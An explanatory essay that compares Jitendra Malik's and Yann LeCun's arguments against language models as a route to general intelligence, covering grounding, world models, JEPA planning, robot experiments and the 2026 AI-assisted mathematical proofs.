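# Jitendra Malik and Yann LeCun on world models and the limits of language models

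## The two researchers and what each has claimed

Jitendra Malik and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who have worked on computer vision for decades. Both doubt that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will lead to general intelligence. Malik is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and also works on robotics. LeCun is a professor at New York University (NYU) and executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a company he founded when he left Meta at the end of 2025. In 2025 they co-wrote *Whole-Body Conditioned Egocentric Video Prediction* and, later that year, *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories*, a paper on humanoid robots written with six other researchers.

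### Malik: from images to robots

Malik was born in Mathura, India, in 1960, received his doctorate from Stanford in 1985, and has taught at Berkeley since January 1986, according to his biography from CITRIS, a University of California research institute. For most of that time he worked on computer vision, the problem of inferring from an image what objects and people it shows and how they are arranged in space. The National Academy of Sciences credits him and his colleagues with techniques including normalized cuts, a way of dividing an image into objects. The method treats the pixels as a network in which similar neighbours are strongly linked, and looks for a division that cuts few strong links without just separating a small group of pixels from the rest.

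In 2014 Malik's group published R-CNN, an object detector built on a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting its many internal numbers. The group first trained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on the narrower task of finding objects in a scene. Makers of language models also begin with general training and follow it with specific training. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, a short comment from 2021, Malik cited R-CNN as evidence that he likes this approach, and his complaint about language models concerns what they learn from.

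Work in Malik's group turned towards robots around 2018, judging by the thesis titles on his home page (*Jitendra Malik*, 2025). Nearly all the earlier titles concern images. *Representations for Visually Guided Actions* and *Computational Sensorimotor Learning* appeared in 2018, and *Rapid Adaptation for Robot Control* followed in 2023. In autumn 2024 he taught a course named "Robots That Learn". *Do as I Do* (2026), from his group, converts ordinary videos of people handling objects into motions for a many-fingered robot hand. He still supervises doctoral students, and Berkeley's AI research laboratory names him as an adviser in its list of 2026 graduates (BAIR, 2026).

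LeCun is no longer a Meta researcher and it is doubtful that Malik still is, though writers often describe both that way. Malik reportedly became research director of Facebook AI Research in Menlo Park, California, in January 2018. *Prof. Jitendra Malik*, an Infosys Prize biography from about 2022, lists that title alongside his Berkeley chair. No institutional biography confirms the starting month or gives an end date. The heading of his 2025 home page lists only the Berkeley chair, which suggests but does not prove that the Meta post had ended.

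### LeCun: convolutional networks, Meta and AMI Labs

LeCun became known for his work on convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filter to every patch of an image. This lets a network that has learned to detect an edge or an eye in one part of an image detect it in any other part. He worked at Bell Labs, headed a department at AT&T Labs and joined NYU in 2003, according to VivaTech (2022), a technology conference. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

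LeCun's interest in world models predates his company. *Learning Abstractions*, a published interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), covers the years he spent training networks to predict what happens next in a video. He hoped a system that could do this would learn, for example, that space has three dimensions and that objects move independently. To his surprise, prediction worked far better on text, which had not been his focus.

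LeCun was founding director of Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, from 2013 to 2017 and the company's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to Brown University's *2026 Lemley Lecture Featuring AI Pioneer Yann LeCun* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) combines the two jobs when it credits him with roughly twelve years as chief scientist. *杨立昆*, a dated list of stories about him on the Chinese site DoNews, lists the announcement of his departure under 20 November 2025. Meta was putting billions of dollars into language models, and he wanted to work on something else.

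AMI Labs launched in January 2026 with headquarters in Paris. Becher (2026) explains in *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* that LeCun sets the company's scientific direction from New York but is not its chief executive. Alex LeBrun, who had worked under him at Meta, runs it day to day. AMI Labs plans to publish research and open-source tools and to sell licensed products, starting with healthcare, robotics, wearable devices and industrial automation. In February, LeBrun expected the first usable results to take about a year.

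Becher reported that the company was then in talks to raise $500 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. On 10 March 2026 DoNews reported that it had raised $1.03 billion at the same valuation, with Nvidia and Samsung among the investors. This was a seed round, a start-up's earliest fundraising. In August 2026 LeCun also joined 224 Ventures, a fund that backs young AI companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*.

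LeCun now says that the industry has bet on the wrong technology, and he chairs a company that profits if he is right. That is a reason to examine his evidence closely. But his financial interest does not explain where the view came from, since he had already argued for world models in 2022, while his employer was building language models.

### Four terms and one cup

Suppose that someone pushes a cup towards the edge of a table.

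A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train mainly to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Its training text includes many sentences in which cups fall and break, so it can predict what will happen to a falling cup. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese article for general readers, uses a falling glass to contrast LLMs with people. A chatbot answers with several hundred words on gravitational potential energy and stress waves, while a five-year-old says that the glass breaks. Both are correct. The example shows that the two learned about falling glasses in different ways, but leaves open whether the difference matters.

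Grounding is the connection between words and the things, sensations and actions they refer to. A person connects "cup" with the weight of a cup in the hand and the clink of china, while a network that has processed only text connects it only with other words. Many current models also process images, so they have some grounding, and much of the later dispute is over how much they need.

The embodiment hypothesis holds that an agent acquires intelligence by sensing and acting in an environment. For example, the hypothesis says that a child understands a cup because she has dropped many things. Malik takes his statement of the hypothesis from the psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser, who wrote that intelligence "emerges in the interaction of an agent with an environment".

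A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. LeCun and Manyika give the definition in words, and in symbols it is

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)),

where s(t) is the state at time t, a(t) is the action, and f is the model. If the cup stands three centimetres from the edge and the action is a push of five centimetres, f should return a cup that is tipping over. An agent with a good f can plan. It tries out several pushes inside the model, sees which of them leaves the cup standing, and only then moves its hand. LeCun also allows for a simpler kind of world model with no action in it, as when an astronomer predicts the path of a planet that nobody can push.

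蒋 traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of external reality and of its own possible actions, and uses it to try out alternatives in advance. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in the same article that the term now stands for whatever present AI systems lack, and that researchers do not know exactly what such a model should represent. World models are also separable from the embodiment hypothesis, because a network without a body might learn from video alone to predict how cups fall.

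### A dated record

These are the statements on which any comparison of the two men has to draw most heavily.

- 2020: Malik gives an interview that contains his clearest known remarks on how far off human-level AI is and how dangerous it might be.
- 2021: Malik answers a Stanford report on "foundation models", large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. He calls LLMs useful "castles in the air".
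- 27 June 2022: LeCun issues a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which makes a world model the basis of any machine that can reason, plan and act.
- 20 March 2023: Malik lectures at Berkeley on the road to AI through sensing and movement. Berkeley Talks' *Jitendra Malik on the sensorimotor road to artificial intelligence* (2023) has him starting the story of intelligence 550 million years ago, with the first animals that could move about.
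- 1 April 2026: LeCun tells an audience at Brown that LLMs are not the future of AI, as Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports.
- 1 October 2026: *Fortune* publishes an interview in which LeCun says he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

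The list makes the record look more balanced than it is, because it includes only a small sample of what LeCun has said. In 2026 alone he also gave the interview with Manyika, co-wrote a paper on what the field should aim for, and repeated his case at the RAISE summit in July, where Dina (2026) covered him in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He has said so much, often bluntly and to general audiences, that a critic can always find a careless version of his position. Malik seldom speaks about the future of AI at length, and his 2021 response is three paragraphs long. His stated views on timelines and danger are therefore six years old and predate ChatGPT, so he may well have changed his mind.

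### What each means by general intelligence

Malik calls the goal "wide" AI, as opposed to "narrow" AI. In his 2021 response, he says a wide intelligence needs perception, interaction, action in a physical world that changes over time, common-sense physics, some grasp of other minds, and language grounded in all of this. He adds that engineers need not copy a baby's development step by step, but that an approach that neglects many of these ingredients is unlikely to succeed. He offers no test for when a system has become wide.

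In 2021 he judged that language models had shown their power only in narrow settings, and he gave machine translation and speech recognition as examples of their usefulness. That judgement is now dated. In the slides for his Brown lecture, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, LeCun begins by granting that AI writes code, passes the bar exam and wins at the International Mathematical Olympiad, then asks why it cannot clear a dinner table. Such systems can still be called narrow only in their ability to deal with the physical world.

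LeCun dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He told Manyika that people generally use it to mean human-level AI, but that human intelligence is not general, because it evolved to meet our species' survival needs. He noted that a $30 gadget beats us at chess. He uses "advanced machine intelligence", the phrase behind his company's name, for the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, which need not reach the human level. He nevertheless says in the same interview that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain.

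*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) turns this complaint into a proposal. LeCun is the third of its four authors. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) means a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. The paper proposes measuring progress by how fast a system picks up a new skill, rather than by a checklist of skills it already has.

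They base part of their case against generality on the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which, roughly, no single learning method is best on every possible problem. A method does well on some problems because it makes assumptions that suit them, and the same assumptions make it do worse on others. They argue that, given limited computing power, a system built only to fold proteins will do it better than one that also has to fold laundry.

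Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of them, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. The two sides are partly discussing different things, since Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without limits and the paper describes what it does with them. The theorems are evidence against a machine that is best at everything, but they have much less force against AGI in the ordinary sense of a machine that can do what people do. Goldfeder and colleagues' objection to that kind of AGI is mostly to the word "general".

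They fault OpenAI's definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing set of benchmarks. But their replacement, SAI, is measured by speed of learning, which also depends on which tasks one chooses to time. SAI covers tasks that have "utility", but they don't define utility.

SAI is also a different goal from Malik's wide AI. Malik lists what an intelligent agent must have, and most of his list comes from living in a physical world. Any design that reaches a set level of performance counts as SAI, though the authors favour world models. A well-engineered combination of separate specialist systems could therefore qualify as SAI. It would be wide in Malik's sense only if the combined system could perceive and act in the world and had language grounded in that world.

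## Why each doubts language models, and what critics answer

Malik starts from how animals and children acquire intelligence, and LeCun starts mostly from the mathematics of prediction. But their arguments overlap, because some of LeCun's depend on Malik's.

### Malik's castles in the air

Malik's 2021 response is short enough to set out as premises and a conclusion:

- An approach that neglects many of the ingredients of wide AI, such as perception, physical action and grounded language, will probably fail.
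- LLMs lack sensorimotor grounding, because nothing in their training connects words to sensing and moving.
- So LLMs are useful, but they are a poor foundation for AI as a whole. They are castles, and they float.

Malik's conclusion was modest. He was questioning the claim that LLMs provide a template for all AI research, and he allowed that the Stanford authors might not have meant anything so strong. He does not object to transformers, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, and has worked on them himself. Part of his complaint is about research strategy. After forty years in the field, he thinks researchers over-invest in whatever currently works. He wanted companies to go on building LLMs while academics tried many other things, which would be sensible advice even if LLMs had no flaws. His example of an LLM was Google's BERT, which fills in missing words and is far weaker than any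 current chatbot.

Malik's first argument that intelligence needs a body comes from evolution. In a March 2023 lecture summarised by Berkeley Talks, he reasoned that an animal that moves to find food has to perceive where to go. He quoted the psychologist James Gibson: "We see in order to move and we move in order to see." *Grounding Language Models in the Physical World* (Pansari, 2023) summarises a podcast interview in which Malik extended the argument to humans. Walking upright freed the hands, the brain developed after the hands did, and language came last. If this history were compressed into 24 hours, language would take up the final two or three minutes, or about a million years if the clock starts with the first moving animals. Malik doubts that all of intelligence arrived in that time.

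Many animals are clever and none has language in the human sense, so intelligence can exist without language. But that doesn't show that language can't lead to intelligence, which is what critics of LLMs need to show. How long language has existed is also a poor measure of its importance. All of mathematics and engineering is recent on an evolutionary timescale, and an LLM starts with the written record of it.

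His argument from childhood is better, because it identifies something specific that a text-only system lacks. A baby who hears "this is a ball" is looking at the ball and wants to throw it. When she starts learning from books, after the age of five, she can build on a basic understanding of objects and people. An LLM starts with text and has no such understanding to build on. In Pansari's summary, Malik would have a robot learn simple concepts through its own senses and movements, then acquire the rest of language by combining them.

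In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers defended the possibility of a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything. Such a being could at least think about mathematics, whose objects nobody sees or touches. If Chalmers is right, a lack of senses doesn't prove that an LLM can't think. Malik could still be right, because a pure thinker would be unable to clear a table, and he counts that sort of ability as part of wide intelligence.

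An experiment with the board game Othello showed that a network that only predicts symbols can build a model of what those symbols describe. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network of the kind used for language on lists of moves alone, without giving it the rules or any indication that there was a board. They could then read the positions of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they edited that activity to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

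Unlike the physical world, though, Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a similar network on the turns that New York taxis took. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its output contained streets that don't exist, and the network often failed to reach its destination when they forced it to take detours. So good predictions are weak evidence that a network has learned an accurate map. I expect what an LLM learns about cups and tables to be similarly uneven, less than Chalmers's pure thinker needs but more than "castles in the air" implies.

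### How much a child sees

LeCun argues that text is too thin a source. In his Brown slides, LeCun puts the training text of a typical LLM at 3 × 10¹³ tokens, the words and fragments of words into which engineers split text. At three bytes each, that comes to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day. He compares this with what reaches a child's brain through the eyes by the age of four. He assumes two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte per second:

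16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

The arithmetic is right. The child is about a quarter ahead, but the inputs are so rough that it is safer to call the two equal. LeCun drew a strong conclusion from the comparison in *AI for the Real World*, a sympathetic interview, when he told Gamble, "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text."

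That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers alone. If the child and the LLM have taken in equal amounts of data, the amount can't explain why only the child understands the dinner table. The explanation has to be the kind of data, which is Malik's grounding argument again. The calculation does show that sensory data is plentiful. The slides equate the child's 16,000 hours with half an hour of YouTube uploads.

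Bytes are also a bad measure of what there is to learn. Two seconds of staring at a wall deliver four million bytes and almost no new information, while "the Earth orbits the Sun" takes about 25 bytes and summarizes centuries of observation. LeCun answered this objection in 2024 by saying that redundancy helps. A network that learns by predicting one part of its input from another can succeed only if the parts are related. That is a good reason to think video can teach a network something, but it doesn't justify measuring how much in bytes. LeCun's own design, JEPA, works by discarding unpredictable visual detail.

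Children born blind are a harder case for LeCun, because they receive nothing through the optic nerve and still grow into intelligent adults. Their example weakens his argument from byte counts but not Malik's argument, since they still have touch, hearing and movement.

### Errors that multiply

An LLM writes one token at a time, choosing each in the light of those before it. In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun argued that this makes long answers unreliable. Suppose that each token has a probability e of sending the answer wrong beyond recovery, and that these errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

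P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is 37%. At 5,000 tokens it is below 1%.

Nobody disputes the algebra, but the assumptions that errors are "beyond recovery" and "independent" are doubtful. A model's earlier output is part of its input, and models trained to reason at length often correct a mistake by redoing the step. If a model repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective e drops to 0.00001, and the 1,000-token answer is right 99% of the time. Accuracy still falls as answers get longer, and at 100,000 tokens it is back to 37%.

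A reliable outside checker helps more. If ten independent attempts each have a 37% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are wrong is only about 1%, and the checker can pick out a correct one. The gain is smaller in practice because attempts by one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are not fully independent.

LeCun accepts much of this. In his interview with Manyika, he says a system can rate its own output by running programs and checking mathematical proofs. He describes generating many answers and choosing the best as a "very primitive form" of search, and says systems that do it are no longer pure LLMs. If so, the formula applies only to a pure LLM answering in a single pass, which is no longer how people attempt hard problems. LeCun's April 2026 slides do not include the formula.

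### Falling pens and planning

His objection to using LLM methods outside language is stronger. A model that predicts the next word has a finite vocabulary, so it can give every candidate a probability. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that means 100,000 numbers. But a black-and-white picture of only 100 by 100 pixels has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible versions, too many for any computer to list a probability for each.

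In his interview with Gamble, LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. We can predict that the pen will fall once the hand lets go, but not in which direction. A network that has to produce the next frame, and is penalized for every wrong pixel, does best by averaging all the possible falls, which produces a blur. LeCun told Gamble that this is why he spent about ten years failing at video prediction.

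Current video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future and drawing it sharply. LeCun's slides state that generative prediction "does not work" for images and video, which is an overstatement if "work" means producing a convincing clip. His better point is that a planner needs a prediction that the pen will fall, whichever way it goes, rather than a convincing clip of one fall.

He is also most dismissive of LLMs when discussing planning. According to Brown University, he said that they are "completely helpless" in the physical world, and that almost none of the systems now sold as agents can predict the outcome of their actions. He told Gamble that LLMs have no ability to search for an answer. Yet he also described chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as a "very, very inefficient way" of getting such models to approach reasoning.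 An inefficient search still counts as search, and if inefficiency is the problem, the objection is about the cost of computation, which developers have been willing to pay.

In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a year later. People rarely write this fact down, but much of what they write assumes it.

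In the interview by LeCun and Manyika, LeCun's general explanation for such successes is that developers pay experts to write answers to common questions and retrain the model on them. Since the possible questions are endless, a model that seemed brilliant can fail on an unfamiliar version of a basic one. This is a better argument than the table because it makes the testable prediction that performance should drop when the wording changes.

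### The mathematics of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) puts its length at more than 250,000 pages. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports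 that the Lean community announced "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

Under the compounding-error formula, an author who wrote 17 million lines without checking any would have to average less than one error in 25 million lines to have an even chance of a flawless proof. Claude didn't need to be that reliable, because Lean rejects faulty steps.

In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), writing from MIT's mathematics department in *Mathematics of the Future*, say that an LLM can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. In October, OpenAI had released a broad range of new results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) saw in all 372 papers "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could put to further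 use. His assessment is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark to Gamble that what LLMs have is an ability to accumulate and retrieve knowledge.

LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and coding. He told Gamble that LLMs work well there because reasoning in those fields consists of "the mere manipulation of symbols". The exception is principled, and it fits Chalmers's point that a thinker without senses could still do mathematics. But LeCun's slides define intelligence as the ability to solve new problems with little or no training for them, and a problem that nobody had solved in 167 years is clearly new. He could reply that developers train these models heavily on mathematics. Even then, he still has to defend the claim that their ability in mathematics won't carry over to the rest of life, which is narrower than the claim that "LLMs are not intelligent".

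The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, thinks that outsiders can't tell how general OpenAI's system is, because the company disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He allows that the system could be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and machine-made training data "with no generality whatsoever". His complaint applies less to the mathematics, which stands however OpenAI produced it, than to using it to forecast progress in tasks that no program can check.

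### Moravec's paradox, on paper and off

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they can match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. Malik and LeCun both cite this as evidence that success with language is a poor guide to competence in the physical world. LeCun asks why AI can prove theorems when he still has no domestic robot and no "Level-5" car, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. He says a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours and a ten-year-old can fill a dishwasher without training.

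The teenager's 20 hours are a misleading measure of how fast people learn, because they follow 17 years of seeing and moving. LeCun would agree, since he thinks her model of the world comes from those years. The paradox doesn't explain why machines have this weakness, and a shortage of data could explain it instead of a missing world model. The internet supplied text in bulk, but the best robot data, as Gamble notes, comes from people operating robots by remote control, and is limited by the number of robots and the hours of skilled operators. If the shortage of data is the main cause, more recordings could fix much of the problem without a new kind of AI.

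In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson said that AI already beats most people at most problems solvable on paper. LeCun responded by citing self-driving cars, domestic robots and house cats. None of these is an example of a problem solvable on paper, so his response doesn't refute Wilson's claim, which looks even stronger after that autumn's proofs.

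## World models and sensorimotor learning: where the two agree and differ

LeCun and Malik have each worked on machines that might do better than language models in the physical world. LeCun wants a machine to choose its actions by predicting their results. Malik's robots mostly learn through practice how to react. In public, the two men agree more than these designs suggest.

### How a JEPA learns and plans

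LeCun's design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). It predicts a representation of what comes next, meaning a list of numbers that encodes an image or a clip, and not the image itself. Take a video frame x of a cup near the edge of a table, a push a, and a frame y from a moment later. Training repeats three steps over many such examples:

1. A network called the encoder, E, turns x into the representation E(x) and y into E(y).
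2. A second network, the predictor P, takes E(x) and a and outputs an estimate of E(y).
3. The training program adjusts the networks to shrink the distance between the estimate and the target, ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖.

The encoder can reduce this distance by leaving out details that nobody could have predicted, such as which way the balanced pen will fall.

The same freedom allows a failure called collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same representation, so the predictor is always right but the representation is useless. To prevent this, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project that included LeCun, computes the target with a second copy of the encoder. The copy's parameters are a slow running average of the first encoder's, and training never adjusts them directly. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues) uses a penalty that pushes the representations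 towards a bell-shaped distribution, which identical representations can't have. Its JEPA has only about 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in hours.

The penalty doesn't always work. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a LeWorldModel that stayed collapsed whether the penalty had a third or three times its usual weight. The proposed fix is a small extra network that must infer an action from the representations before and after it, which it can't do if the encoder has dropped everything the action changed.

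To plan, a robot needs a goal, which it receives as a picture. The encoder turns the picture into z_g and the present camera view into z. A search program then looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimize

‖P(z; a₁, …, a_T) − z_g‖,

the distance between the predicted end state and the goal. It draws hundreds of random action sequences, keeps the ones that end nearest the goal, draws new ones around those, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action only, looks again and makes a new plan, so that a bad prediction does limited damage. LeCun also expects planning of this kind to make machines safe by design.

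*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) points out that the standard method's formula scores a plan only by where it ends. A plan can therefore score well because the model predicted an impossible step along the way.

### How well the planners work

Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having a predictor fill in their representations. This stage used no action data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and the recorded positions of its gripper. The video had no labels for what the arm was trying to do or whether it succeeded. They tested the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

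For comparison they used Octo, a vision-language-action model (VLA). Engineers usually build a VLA by extending a vision-and-language model so that it also outputs actions. These are the success rates, averaged over ten trials in each laboratory:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

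The figures are rough. The arm succeeded far more often at moving a box to a new place than at grasping one, even though moving a box requires grasping it. Either the two set-ups differed in a way that affected the results, or twenty trials are too few to compare the tasks reliably.

For the pick-and-place tasks, people also did the long-range part of the planning by giving the arm photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, or nearly five minutes for an 18-step task. That was still much faster than Cosmos, a video generator the researchers adapted for the same job, which needed four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task.

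They say longer plans are difficult because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and because errors accumulate as each prediction builds on the one before. This accumulation of errors is the same kind of problem that LeCun held against LLMs, although a robot using a world model can correct some of the error by looking again after every action.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues, including LeCun, try to solve this in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) by planning at two levels. In ID-WM, their system, a high-level model proposes states that the robot could reach within about 25 steps, without working out how. The planner links five of these states into a route towards the goal. A low-level world model then finds the actions that lead from each state to the next, so neither level has to search very far ahead.

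Zhou and colleagues report a 135% gain over single-level planning, from an average of 41% success to 96% across their six main test settings. All six are simulations in which the program moves through a maze, gets past a wall, or pushes a T-shaped block into position. The single-level planner already solved 97% of the mazes, and nearly all of the gain comes from the block-pushing tests.

When the block's goal was always the same, a program that imitates recorded behaviour succeeded every time, as did ID-WM. When the goal was random, the imitation program succeeded 21% of the time in one version of the task and 15% in another, while ID-WM succeeded 77% and 100% of the time. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that planning works better in situations that did not come up in training.

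But in those tests the planner received exact positions. When it worked from camera images, its success rate with random goals was 26%. The single-level planner scored zero on the same task, so the second level still helped, but extracting a usable state from pixels remains a large part of the problem.

### Malik's robots learn to react

The clearest example of Malik's approach is a four-legged robot trained to cross unfamiliar ground without a camera. *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained it entirely in simulation, in two stages.

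In the first stage, a policy, which maps what the robot senses to what it does next, learned to walk by trial and error in a simulator. The simulator gave it information a real robot wouldn't have, such as the friction of the ground, the load on its back and the strength of its motors. An encoder compressed 17 such values into eight numbers. In the second stage, another network learned to estimate those eight numbers from the last half-second of joint movements and commands. For example, a leg moving less than commanded can indicate something about the load or the ground.

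On the real robot, the second network updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy issues a hundred commands a second. The robot relies on what it has learned about how slippery ground feels and what to do on it, rather than searching through possible futures.

The robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It got down the steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although it had not been trained on stairs. In simulated tests, it succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 52.1% without the second network and 76.2% for a version that was told the true conditions. Using half a second of the robot's own movements, the second network therefore provided almost nine-tenths of the benefit of knowing the conditions. The robot still fell after sudden drops, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that a walking robot also needs vision to be reliable.

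A robot that is slipping can't wait 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC to plan. The walking policy can only walk and can't use a photograph as a goal, while V-JEPA 2-AC can attempt any goal that someone can photograph. Because the two methods are good at different things, they compete less directly than the debate suggests.

Malik's group has since turned to robot hands. In *Beyond Binary*, Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026) tested a four-fingered hand on fitting a peg into a hole without vision. Using only its joint sensors, the hand succeeded in 43% of trials. Adding touch, reduced to the strength and location of the force on each fingertip, raised the rate to 78%. Raw touch readings raised it to only 48%, possibly because simulators reproduce them badly. A human expert succeeded in every trial and took about a fifth as long.

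Chen, Mukadam and colleagues (2026), in *PTLD*, with Malik again a co-author, recorded touch from a real hand instead of simulating it. Cameras tracked the object during recording, and the team then trained a network to work without them. With touch, the hand did 182% better at rotating an object than with policies that used joint sensors alone. On a harder task, turning an object to a series of target positions, the average rose from 2.1 targets to 3.3, but the results varied widely and there were only ten trials. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a review that covers other groups' work, finds that adding touch consistently helps robots deal with unfamiliar objects. Internet video contains none of this touch information.

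One of Pan and colleagues' results fits LeCun's view better. They also trained the hand to balance a ball on a plate and examined the policy's internal activity in simulation. That activity encoded the ball's position fairly well but its speed poorly. They suggest that the policy may react to where the ball is, whereas people predict where it will roll. The human expert balanced the ball for about nine seconds and the robot for less than five.

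### The exchanges of June and August 2026

On 5 June 2026, Malik advised vision researchers in a post on X not to focus too much on VLAs, because contact, force, touch and proprioception (the sense of one's body's position and movement) are central. LeCun agreed and added that acting requires predicting the consequences of one's actions. He also declared that "VLAs are dead", which Malik had not said.

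Their reasons differ. Malik was complaining about missing senses, so a VLA with good touch sensors would largely address his complaint. LeCun would still object if it went straight from sensing to acting. Malik's four-legged robot also falls short by LeCun's standard because, although it has the right senses, it doesn't predict consequences.

On 23 August LeCun endorsed Malik's definition of a world model and distinguished such a model from a video generator. But Malik is not fond of the term "world model". In slides for a Stanford course, Gu (2026) quotes an undated remark in which Malik says there was already a good name, "dynamics model", which control theorists began using in 1960. He complains that people now have to ask which definition of "world model" they are discussing.

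In control theory, a dynamics model is the same function f that LeCun calls a world model, so he and Malik can easily agree on a definition. Malik can accept that definition without putting such a model inside a robot. His robots do depend on a version of f, the physics simulator, which engineers wrote by hand. Rapid Motor Adaptation used the simulator for nearly 1.3 billion steps of training, but the real robot walks without it. LeCun wants the machine to learn f for itself, largely from video, and to use it every time it acts.

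### Is the quarrel about data or method?

Malik objects to what LLMs learn from rather than to how they learn. His group applied the LLM method to movement in *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction* (Radosavovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They trained a transformer to predict the next sensor readings and motor commands in recordings of walking, which they call "the sentences of the physical world". Some recordings came from YouTube videos of people, which contain no motor commands, so for those the network predicted only the body's movements. The humanoid robot it controlled walked around San Francisco over the course of a week, on pavements, dirt and tiled plazas.

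The training data included 10,000 ten-second walks by a controller that had already learned through trial and error, so the robot did not learn to walk from scratch by prediction. When it walks, it uses only the predicted commands and discards the predicted sensor readings. It has learned something like a world model but does not plan with it.

LeCun objects to predicting raw input when the input is as rich as video, and to acting without first searching over possible actions. He does not object to predicting each step from the ones before, since the predictor in V-JEPA 2-AC is a transformer that does this much as an LLM does.

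LeCun is more flexible in his research than in his slides, even about his objection to predicting raw input. *Whole-Body Conditioned Egocentric Video Prediction* (2025), which he wrote with Malik and others, presents a model that generates first-person video from the movements of a person's whole body. It uses diffusion, a technique common in image generators. Because it predicts what follows from an action, it counts as a world model, though the paper calls its planning results "preliminary". The high-level model in ID-WM also uses diffusion, but it generates states rather than pictures.

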